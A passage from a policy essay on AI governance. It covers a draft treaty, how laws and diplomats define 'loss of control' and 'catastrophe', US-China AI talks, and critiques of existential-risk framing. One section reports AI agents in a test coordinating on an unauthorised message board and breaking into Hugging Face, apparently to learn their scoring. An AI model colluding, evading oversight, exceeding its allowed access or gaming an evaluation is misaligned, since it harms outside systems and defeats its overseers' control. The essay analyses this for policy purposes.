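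Many governments also want more AI. Before the UN's 2026 dialogue on AI, governments were the only group consulted that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms, Xinhua reported. Participants supported an initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, but they also wanted shared regional pools of AI chips. Under the draft, pools of any size would operate only under inspection, and a country that did not join could find it very hard to buy the chips. A country that wants more AI could accept the first three steps of the argument and still refuse to sign.

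Supporters can reply that narrower rules require less intrusive measures. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, and neither had to open a data centre to the other. If developers only had to show their own government that a system couldn't copy itself, as the IDAIS proposals suggest, the rule would require testers but no worldwide census of chips. Notifying a rival of an accident requires even less. The draft requires so much more because it is meant to stop anyone, anywhere, from building superintelligence even once.

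But lighter measures also give less protection. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. A government that puts the chance of extinction at 20% may find that delay far too short, while one that puts it at 0.1% will probably find the full treaty too burdensome. Governments that disagree about acceptable risk will therefore also disagree about how much inspection to accept.

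Another reply is that every security treaty has thick means. States with opposed ideologies have accepted inspections and unequal rules, and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty lets a few countries keep weapons that it denies to the others. Ordinary regulation can be intrusive too. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant.

This is a good answer to the objection that thick means make agreement impossible, but it helps less in judging whether this particular agreement is worth its downsides. Scher and colleagues say that precedents show only that governments can carry out such measures, not that the measures will succeed. They also found no ready precedent for what they would require of a country that leaves the agreement. And unlike warheads, which have no civilian use, the same AI chips can serve a hospital or train a dangerous system.

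Scher and colleagues also argue that doing nothing would redistribute power even more. They think that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. That should worry a government that expects superintelligence soon, even one that would have no seat on the council, but a government that doesn't expect it would still see mainly the treaty's drawbacks.

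Better inspection methods could ease some of those burdens. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, wants scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to develop independent checks that don't expose a model's weights or a company's trade secrets. Such checks would make inspection easier to accept, but Dong thinks it naive to expect verification to remove politics from technology altogether. Countries outside the council would still have to bargain for a say in the rules. Members of the draft agreement could at least buy and use AI chips under supervision, which may be a better reason to join than survival for a country that mainly wants to build its own capacity.

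## Vague terms in AI diplomacy and law

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty leaves very little to interpretation, and even states how many chips a cluster may contain before inspectors have to monitor it. Diplomats often do the opposite and use constructive ambiguity, which is deliberately vague wording that each government can read in its own way, so that parties who disagree can sign the same text. This postpones the dispute that would otherwise have prevented them from signing. Negotiators who start from the shared goal of survival will be tempted to use such wording, because "human control" and "catastrophe" sound clear enough to sign but mean very different things to different people.

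### A missing word in Resolution 242

In June 1967 Israel captured the Sinai, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights in six days. Arab governments wanted all of this land back, while Israel wanted peace agreements and secure borders first. In July a Latin American draft that called for withdrawal from "all the territories" fell short of a two-thirds majority in the UN General Assembly. In November all fifteen members of the Security Council voted for Resolution 242, a text proposed by the British ambassador, Lord Caradon. It calls on Israel's forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict".

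Israel argued that it could keep some of the land because the resolution did not say "all the". Arab governments pointed to the French version, where "des territoires occupés" reads more naturally as "from the occupied territories", and to the preamble, which calls it inadmissible to acquire territory by war.

Egypt, Jordan and Israel each accepted the resolution according to its own interpretation. The UN sent a Swedish diplomat, Gunnar Jarring, to help them reach a settlement, but he failed, and another war followed in 1973. Egypt and Israel then used the resolution as a basis for their 1979 peace treaty, under which Israel returned all of the Sinai. The argument over the West Bank and the Golan Heights has gone on for nearly sixty years. A more precise resolution might not have done any better, since it probably would not have passed.

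The parties in 1967 knew what they were disagreeing about and could have drawn the two readings on a map. Vague wording on AI can be worse, because if neither government has a definite reading in mind, neither knows which dispute they have put off, or whether there is one.

### What counts as loss of control, or as a catastrophe

Lawmakers and expert bodies have started to define these terms, and their definitions differ a great deal. Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists loss of control among the risks that signatories must assess, and defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Because the definition includes the word "reliably", a company whose shutdown command worked only nine times out of ten would arguably have lost control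 already.

The International AI Safety Report is a review of the evidence by about a hundred experts, backed by more than thirty governments. Its February 2026 edition reserves the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. By this definition, the company with the unreliable shutdown command would not have lost control, because it could try the command again.

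China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued by a national committee on cybersecurity standards in September 2025, warns of a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, and competes with humans for control. Most of these developments could be observed, but there is no accepted test for self-awareness, and a system could be dangerous without being self-aware.

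American states have defined catastrophic risk mainly by the amount of harm. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, it is a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. New York's legislature originally set the casualty threshold at 100 in its RAISE Act, but the amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's.

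| Text | Deaths or injuries | Damage | Behaviour that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No minimum | No minimum | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| International AI Safety Report | No minimum | No minimum | Systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it |
| China's framework | No minimum | No minimum | A system acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control |
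| California's SB 53 | More than 50 | Or more than $1 billion | A model helps make weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | Or more than $1 billion | Much the same as in California |

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed more than a tenth of humanity, about 16 million times California's threshold for deaths. Someone who reads that experts and legislators worry about "catastrophic risk" from AI could easily think they mean the same thing.

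California has a good reason to set a low threshold, because a court can still punish a company for an accident that kills 60 people. A rule about smaller disasters may also catch mistakes that could lead to a much larger one. But such a rule goes beyond protecting human survival and is partly an ordinary industrial safety law.

The numbers also make the law look more exact than it is. SB 53 uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. Lawyers can argue about whether a model "materially" contributed to a death, or whether it evaded control or only misunderstood an instruction. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and the EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. So diplomats can't simply borrow these definitions for the uses of AI that rival governments fear most from each other.

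### One break-in, several verdicts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to Roytburg, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that his team had used an open Chinese model in its defence because safeguards had stopped it from using closed American ones.

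Most people would probably say that OpenAI had lost control of its agents. That is a reasonable reading under the EU's code, since the company failed to direct them reliably. The code also asks signatories, including OpenAI, to report serious cybersecurity breaches, even if nobody is hurt. The break-in was not a loss of control by the International AI Safety Report's definition, however, because nothing suggests that the agents are still running beyond anyone's reach. China's framework fits in part, since the agents got into outside systems but don't seem to have been competing with humans for power.

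The answer is least clear under California's law. No deaths or injuries have come to light, so the break-in was not a catastrophe as the law defines it. Companies must also report "critical safety incidents", but a loss of control counts as one only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The agents were in a test, but it was designed to test hacking rather than provoke deception. It isn't clear whether using an unauthorised message board was deception or just a breach of the rules.

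A judge may settle some of this. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). If the case goes to judgment, the court will have to say what adequate safeguards would have been, and other companies will know a little more about what the state expects. If two governments disagreed about the same break-in, they would have no such court to decide the matter.

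### What the United States and China have agreed since 2024

China and the United States reached their first and clearest understanding on AI in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their officials had held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva that May. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the understanding in almost the same words as the US government did, so Chinese and American readers at least see nearly the same wording.

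The sentence covers the decision to use the weapons but not the information behind it. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI-generated warning would still be making the decision, but that may not reassure anyone. The understanding also had no follow-up for some time. According to Fudan University, a second round of the dialogue never got onto the agenda after Donald Trump returned to office in early 2025.

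Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the talks. On the flight home he told reporters that he and Xi had discussed possibly working together on AI guardrails. Asked which ones, he said "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. The two governments had signed nothing and had not publicly agreed what the guardrails would cover. A few days later China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue between governments.

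Treasury secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, speaking of a protocol on best practices that would keep "non-state actors" from obtaining powerful models. Fudan University's commentary points out that this shifted the discussion from what the two militaries might do to each other to enemies both countries could agree on, such as terrorists or criminals attacking the financial system. That is a sensible place for rivals to start, but Bessent also said he wanted to put American values into AI models and spread them around the world, which Chinese officials are unlikely to see as neutral.

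China had its own reasons to be interested in a protocol. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute traces part of the momentum to Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model. Beijing first treated the model's abilities as hype, or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access. Later it began to worry that American companies would build powerful cyberattack tools and keep them to themselves, leaving Chinese networks exposed. Lee thinks this gives China an incentive to support rules on misuse and crisis communication, although it also hopes to use AI agents to leap ahead. So the two governments could want the same protocol for different reasons, as in an incompletely theorized agreement, but they hadn't yet agreed on the rule itself.

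Trump and Xi met again at the White House on 24 September. Hours beforehand, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. According to China's account of the meeting, quoted at length in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*, Xi said that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, and that AI must be kept under human control. In the same account, Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate on it. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning, so China's was then the only official record of what Trump said in the meeting.

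On 26 September, China and the United States each listed what they had agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for "AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has nearly identical sentences about a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents". The White House said that the leaders had also agreed to use the new term, but Xinhua's list omits this and uses "AI". According to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of words, which stops short of adopting the term.

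The difference is probably harmless for now, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. He objects to "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound fake. But the 2025 open letter reserved the word for AI far more capable than any human. By that definition there has never been an SI incident, so a government that wanted to hide an accident could claim it had none to report. Neither list defines an "incident" or gives a deadline for reporting one. Bessent originally proposed that the governments notify each other of incidents that affect national security, but neither text repeats that condition.

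The accounts diverged further after the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured minimum guardrails but had not defined them. According to BigGo Finance, he said the same day that he opposed strong regulation of super intelligence. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) also reported that their approaches differed, with Xi calling for the technology to stay under human control.

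The next day Bessent told CNBC about a much more definite understanding on military AI. AsiaOne quotes him as saying the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later in the interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These are different rules, because "any military decisions" would include a drone choosing which truck to hit. If the rule covers only the launch of a major operation, a general could order an offensive and leave every later choice to machines.

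Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention an understanding on military AI. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but presents this as his own remark. The article does report a joint decision to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, so it did not omit agreements as a rule. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the military understanding.

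Xi may have agreed and preferred not to publicise it, or he may have made a general remark that Bessent described as a commitment. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the understanding in writing. Until they do, an American officer who relied on it would be relying on one side's recollection of a conversation.

### Human control over what

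People use "human control" for at least three different things, which is part of the difficulty. Bessent's account of Shenzhen and the Lima sentence are about humans deciding whether to use force. Bessent's proposed protocol from May is about states controlling the companies that build AI and the people who use it. The control half of the survival standard is about whether humanity can still correct or stop an AI system.

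A country can have any one kind of control over an AI system without the others. A general might approve every target that a system proposes, even though the system has spread across so many computers that nobody could switch it off. Conversely, an automatic gun on a warship may fire without human approval, but a sailor can turn it off. A government might keep a powerful model away from every terrorist and still be unable to change what the model does.

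Xi's sentence that AI must be kept under human control could mean any of them. In the September account it comes straight after the sentence about misuse and abuse, which suggests control over users. That reading would suit a ruling party that already supervises its technology companies closely. Others would take the sentence to be about loss of control. Roytburg noted that Xi's wording nearly repeated what speakers had told the Security Council the day before. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, who wanted AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". Another was Pakistan's foreign minister, who put human judgement and control first, though Pakistan also warned that safety measures must not become a way to deny others technology. Demonstrating control, as Bengio wanted, would require tests and access for outsiders, and access to chips might depend on passing those tests. Pakistan could therefore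 endorse the language of human control while resisting such measures.

So far, the United States and China have mostly dealt with control over force and control over users. The September dialogue is broad enough to include runaway systems, and somebody could use the incident channel to report one. But neither government has publicly committed to keeping the ability to stop the AI it builds. Their agreements could still reduce the danger of extinction, since terrorists with a biological weapon or a nuclear launch based on a computer error might kill an enormous number of people. The agreements do much less about the danger that the control clause of the survival standard is meant to prevent.

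### "Meaningful human control" in the weapons talks

The longest test of such a phrase has been the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed in 2013 that every attack should be under "meaningful human control". The following year, governments began discussing these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Many governments soon adopted the phrase.

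The term was popular partly because it left open questions that divided its supporters. Some thought a human should approve each target. Others thought it was enough for a commander to decide where and for how long a weapon could search for targets, or for someone to be able to call it off.

The United States has kept to its own wording since 2012, when Pentagon policy began to require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate may vary with the weapon and the battle. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it described them narrowly, listing features such as being impossible to stop once started and being able to learn to exceed human expectations. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China could support the ban and go on developing almost everything its armed forces were likely to use.

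In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof observed that the phrase had very wide support but that there was no agreement on what it required. She still saw value in a flexible standard, because it gave supporters and opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons something to discuss together, and governments could apply it to weapons not yet invented.

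Crootof worried that governments might settle on a meaning of "meaningful human control" that weakened existing law. The law of war already requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to avoid harming civilians out of proportion to the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. She argued that these duties should be the minimum for any interpretation of the phrase. If governments counted any human approval as meaningful, an officer who pressed a button every few seconds without looking at the screen would seem to satisfy the standard, though he had taken no precautions. Requiring approval for every shot could also go wrong, because it might forbid the use of a warship's automatic gun when it would save lives and endanger no civilians.

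Twelve years of talks have not produced a treaty on these weapons. In 2019 governments endorsed eleven guiding principles, which require humans to remain responsible for decisions to use weapons but do not use the disputed phrase. In 2023 they gave their group of experts until 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. One of the group's drafts uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term "judgement" with the campaigners' term "control" and replaces one undefined adjective with another. The group works by consensus, so a single government that prefers the uncertainty can preserve it. Meanwhile, armies in Ukraine and elsewhere have been using increasingly autonomous drones.

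Supporters of the phrase can fairly say that it kept governments with opposed aims in the same talks, and that campaigners would have had little influence on them from outside. Demanding a precise ban immediately would probably have driven out the countries with the most advanced weapons. But delaying a ban suited those countries, which could keep building weapons during the talks.

Negotiators on the loss of control of AI are in a weaker position than the weapons negotiators Crootof wrote about. Even if the weapons talks never define "meaningful", soldiers still have to obey the law of war. No comparable body of law specifies how reliably a company must be able to shut down its AI systems. States may have a duty to protect life and take precautions, as Druzin and colleagues argue, but that duty doesn't specify what an engineer or inspector should test.

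### When vagueness helps

A vague text is most useful when someone can settle its meaning later, but before the harm it is meant to prevent. California's legislature could reasonably leave "loss of control" undefined because courts can interpret the phrase case by case and legislators can amend the law after an embarrassing result. EU regulators can likewise ask a company what it means by reliably shutting down a model.

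No court could impose a reading of Resolution 242 on Israel and its neighbours, but Egypt and Israel were able to settle their part of the dispute by treaty twelve years later because the land was still there to bargain over. Two governments that disagree about whether an AI system is under control may have much less time, and they would have nothing left to negotiate after a permanent loss of control.

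The US–China dialogue could become a place to work out what the terms mean. Analysts cited by CBS News thought the September summit had achieved no major breakthrough, but they valued the working groups it set up because these might keep disputes from escalating. Such a group can't overrule either government, but it could go through real cases, starting with the Hugging Face break-in. American and Chinese officials could each say whether they would have expected a message about it, how soon, and with what details. If their answers differed, they would find out before a crisis. They could also ask whether each of Bessent's three versions of the understanding on military AI would allow a drone to choose its own target once a human had launched the operation.

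Vagueness misleads when people act on a reading the other side never accepted. An American commander who believes China has promised to keep a human involved in every military decision may assume Beijing ordered a strike by a malfunctioning drone, and respond accordingly. An American legislator who has heard that the two presidents agreed on human control may see no urgency in funding research on how to keep it. Both would have been more careful if the two governments had admitted that they hadn't yet agreed on anything.

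## The objection that existential risk is not a neutral frame

The argument for starting from survival depends on survival being common ground that favors no religion, ideology or country. Critics from several disciplines deny that it is. They object to how scholars define existential risk, whose fears the idea expresses, which other problems it pushes aside, what powers it gives governments, and who bears the burden of rules meant to reduce it. People tend to treat these as a single objection, but answering one may not answer another.

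### Two meanings of "neutral"

A rule has neutrality of justification if the reasons for it don't assume that one way of life is better than another. It has neutrality of effect if nobody loses more from it than anyone else. Suppose a city bans coal fires because the smoke kills people. The ban has neutrality of justification because a monk and a merchant can both accept that reason, but it lacks neutrality of effect because it is hardest on a family that can't afford another kind of heating.

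Rawls thought that no political arrangement could be neutral in its effects, because any set of institutions makes some ways of life easier to maintain than others. Step 1 of the argument, that almost every set of values needs survival and control, requires only neutrality of justification. Step 5, that the rule leaves other disputes open, is harder to defend on that basis alone, since a rule could give power to one side even if it contains no claim about who ought to have it.

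| Objection | What the critics say | Neutrality it challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Existential risk" assumes a high-technology ideal of the future | Justification |
| Culture | "The" catastrophe is one that colonised peoples have already been through | Mostly justification |
| Attention | People whom AI harms today have to wait | Effect |
| Power | Emergency measures strengthen states that are already strong | Effect, and justification if "humanity" is a cover for their interests |
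| Interests | Limits on AI preserve the leaders' advantage | Effect |

### An ideal of the future inside the definition

The best-known criticism of the definition comes from inside the field. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the study of existential risk grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" with three main beliefs. Transhumanists see value in people becoming something more than human. Total utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible, whoever has it. Strong longtermists think people should often decide what to do now based on the far future. When they wrote the paper's 2021 version, Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed.

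Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers the loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. He explained potential in terms of "technological maturity", roughly the highest achievable level of economic productivity and control over nature. Never reaching that level counts as an existential catastrophe. So a world in which people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would belong in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone, even though someone with different values, such as an Amish farmer, might well call it a success.

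Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people share the values behind this classification. Fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. They acknowledge that a view isn't wrong just because it is unusual, but they think it is dangerous for a small and wealthy group to decide which risks everyone else should worry about.

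Ord tried to avoid the problem by leaving humanity's potential undefined. He proposed that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell which risks threaten humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is. For example, Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe, but somebody who cares most about freedom or equality may not see why. Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's definition in this respect, because readers can see its values and reject them.

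The narrow definition of extinction avoids most of this objection. The survival standard doesn't depend on potential or technological maturity, and the farmers' billion years would meet it. Cremer and Kemp themselves assume that most people would agree to avoid extinction, and they recommend studying extinction risk separately from what makes a good society. Supporters still have to distinguish extinction from existential catastrophe in practice. Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century includes futures in which people survive, but journalists have repeatedly reported it as the chance of extinction.

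Avoiding loss of control is a less neutral goal than avoiding extinction, because it depends on the view that people ought to direct their own affairs. Someone who believes in a benevolent machine ruler would dispute that. The goal doesn't depend on the view that technology must advance, since a society that never built advanced AI couldn't lose control of it.

The techno-utopian ideal can also return when someone turns the goal of avoiding extinction into a policy. Cremer and Kemp complain that Ord's *The Precipice* ranks AI as the greatest existential risk of the next hundred years and then recommends research on building it safely, when governments could also delay or stop its development. They suspect that Ord either regards the technology as inevitable or wants it for other reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, motivated by the same fear, would halt development,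 possibly for decades. Avoiding extinction therefore doesn't commit anyone to building superintelligence, and anyone who says it does is adding another value or a prediction.

### Worlds that have already ended

Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, objects to stories about climate change that treat social collapse as a future event. In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, Whyte points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured what others dread, including the collapse of ecosystems, forced relocation and the break-up of their cultures. Whyte quotes the scholar Larry Gross, who wrote that "Indians survived the apocalypse". In the nineteenth century, the United States moved many Potawatomi from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma, where the climate, plants and animals were different.

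Whyte was writing about the climate, but the loss he describes resembles what some people fear from AI. His people, the Potawatomi, survived, but outsiders took over most of the decisions about their land and government. He thinks their ancestors would have seen the present as a dystopia in which the group could hardly act for itself. People who worry about loss of control to AI fear that humans will likewise be alive but not in charge. Barnett and Scher apply the term "loss of control" only to humanity as a whole, which excludes what happened to the Potawatomi. A Potawatomi reader could reasonably ask why such a loss is a catastrophe for humanity only when machines inflict it on everyone.

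Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) go further in *Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'*, asking whose world popular writers on extinction expect to end and arguing that these writers are really trying to secure "white futures". One of their examples is the economist Robin Hanson, who suggested in 2008 that hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers could live in underground refuges and repopulate the Earth after a disaster. They read this as a proposal to imprison and enslave people of colour.

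Hanson, in *Bizarre Accusations*, replies that he meant to hire such people, with their consent, and asks how repopulating the world with people of colour would promote whiteness. He seems right about consent, since nothing in the passage he reproduces suggests force. But he does take for granted there that the survivors should return to farming and then to industry. It is therefore still fair to ask whose world they would be rebuilding, even if the charge about his motives is unfair.

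Davidson (2024), in *The Apocalypse from Below*, calls the general complaint "false universalism", in which prosperous people in rich countries present their own fears as everyone's. Oppressed groups have used visions of the end of the world to understand their situation and imagine alternatives, and he still defends these warnings "from below", but not warnings from the powerful. By that test, an AI executive's warning about extinction looks suspect. The test may be a good guide to the politics of a warning, but not to whether the warning is true.

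A supporter can also reply that catastrophes are usually worst for the poor. Whyte notes that his people have poorer health, less wealth and less capacity to protect their environment than their neighbours. A pandemic or a failed harvest is most dangerous to families without savings and countries without reserves, so preventing one should benefit them most. This reply works better for large disasters than for extinction, which would kill everyone. It also doesn't show what poor people would choose, since they may have more to gain from a risky technology, as Jones's model suggests.

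Indigenous thought also contains its own reasons for wanting humanity to continue. Whyte discusses an Anishinaabe word, *aanikoobijigan*, that means both ancestor and descendant, and says that people use such ideas to ask how they can become good ancestors. This idea resembles Ord's picture of a partnership between generations, but it developed independently of Edmund Burke and Silicon Valley. The cultural objection therefore doesn't show that the wish for survival is parochial. The objection about scope remains, because a standard that protects only the species would be met even if many peoples lost their land, language or power to decide.

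### Attention taken from present harms

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. In the Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues objected to the word "priority". They accept that a rogue superintelligence could in principle kill everyone, and they don't want research on the danger to stop. But governments pass only so many laws a year, and researchers can study only so many problems. If extinction risk moves up the list, they argue, then surveillance, biased software, lost jobs and the manipulation of voters must move down.

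They also claim that putting extinction first may make it harder to deal with known harms, but that dealing with known harms doesn't make extinction harder to prevent. For example, limits on releasing AI models openly might help stop a system from spreading beyond control, but they could also make AI companies less transparent and protect monopolies. If researchers had to fill in questionnaires about extinction, they might spend less time checking their models for bias.

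The essay compares the argument for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of hell outweighs everything else because hell is infinitely bad. The comparison is a good reason to distrust calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous number of future people. It doesn't apply to Jones's case for spending on safety, which uses ordinary values for the lives of people alive today and a risk of about 1%. Richards and colleagues thought the real risk was far lower, partly because AI depends on humans for its power and chips, which would give people plenty of chances to step in. They wrote in 2023, three years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. After that incident, a problem of control is no longer purely hypothetical, though the incident doesn't refute their argument, since people still run the power stations.

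The claim that the conflict runs only one way is doubtful, because a regulator who spends the year on biased hiring software also has less time for dangerous capabilities. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports that some researchers on catastrophic risk compare an exclusive focus on present harms to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. The two camps also dispute which of them gets more than its share of money.

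Some experimental evidence suggests that talk of extinction doesn't distract the public from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, showed different news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which already worried them more. This is reassuring about public opinion, but reading a headline doesn't force anyone to choose between risks. A parliament that has time for only one AI bill a year may have to put off addressing immediate harms if it uses that bill for frontier models.

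The usual answer is to look for rules that serve both concerns. Richards and colleagues agree that autonomous AI should have no part in the nuclear chain of command. Bristow and colleagues find that the two camps support many of the same policies and worry about some of the same causes, such as competitive pressure and unaccountable companies. Mandatory incident reporting could expose both systems that discriminate and systems that evade their operators.

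The attention objection has little force where the same rule addresses both existential risk and present harms. It still applies where the two concerns conflict, as they do over open models or a fixed research budget. It is also stronger against people who want survival dealt with before anything else, because they are asking those whom AI harms today to wait. Someone who wants every AI policy to meet the survival standard can still spend most of the budget on present harms.

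### Who acts on humanity's behalf

Scholars of international relations call it "securitisation" when a leader declares something a threat to survival and thereby justifies measures that people would not normally accept. Governments have most often done this in the name of the nation. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposed doing it in the name of humankind instead, partly because he thought treating man-made threats to the species as national security matters could make them worse.

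In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) doubt that the change is so simple. Someone has to speak for humanity and choose how to protect it, and in practice the already powerful are likely to do so. Hobson and Corry warn that the new kind of security could serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They add that past definitions of humanity have left people out, and that empires have used violence in the name of civilisation.

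Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats from risks. An approaching army is a threat, and the emergency ends when it goes home. A risk is only the possibility of future harm, so a government may never be able to say it has gone. Measures against a risk can therefore spread further and last longer. Hobson and Corry cite Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might make it easy to devastate civilisation, and say that taking it seriously could lead to surveillance of the whole planet.

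The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty shows why this is a practical concern. It gives two governments control of the rules, allows attacks on countries that never signed, and has no end date. A supporter could defend each provision as necessary, but leaders have usually defended emergency powers in the same way.

Other designs avoid much of the danger. A legislature can pass an AI law in the ordinary way, let courts review how officials use it, and have it lapse unless renewed. California passed its law on frontier models without suspending normal politics. Hobson and Corry leave open whether existential security would bring necessary collective action or erode ordinary politics. Their objection is strongest against treaties that have to work quickly and everywhere, which people who expect an early catastrophe consider necessary.

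Scher and colleagues warn that power could become even more concentrated without a treaty. This is a reason to prefer some treaty to none, but a poor reason to accept a particular treaty when another would share power more widely.

### Frozen leads and open models

In September 2026 Pakistan told the United Nations that it supported calls to pace the most advanced AI, but that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports similar concerns from other governments, which wanted a part in writing the rules and more access to AI. Pakistan accepts the reason for slowing down but objects to what might follow, so its position illustrates how a proposal can have one of the two kinds of neutrality without the other.

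A limit on training new models affects countries differently even if its text is the same for all. Under the draft treaty, people could keep using existing models, so a country whose companies had already built good ones would keep them, while a country without any could build only small ones. The advantage might shrink as the old models became less useful, but the treaty could last for decades.

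In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) complains that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Other countries have already had trouble planning around what the two rivals do. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the US government reportedly cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten large Chinese companies. The think tank ORF Middle East notes that India and the Gulf states had expected such chips to stay out of China. Some countries had made concessions in return for preferential access, and could fairly ask what they had gained. In November the United States tightened its limits again.

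The same analysis highlights Bessent's remark that the United States could hold talks on AI with China because "we are in the lead". If Washington cooperates only while it is ahead, weaker countries have reason to suspect that a safety agreement is partly meant to preserve its lead.

Many of these countries depend on open models, which anyone can download and run themselves. Former Egyptian prime minister Essam Sharaf warned in Cairo that AI could make poorer countries more dependent on foreign software, data and computing power, according to Global Times' *China provides practical pathway for Global South countries to seize opportunities* (2026). The article, from Chinese state media, presents China's open models as the remedy, a claim China has an obvious interest in making. Stan's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) reported that China's top diplomat called for a global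 body for AI cooperation in June, while the G7 countries were discussing access to American models for "trusted partners".

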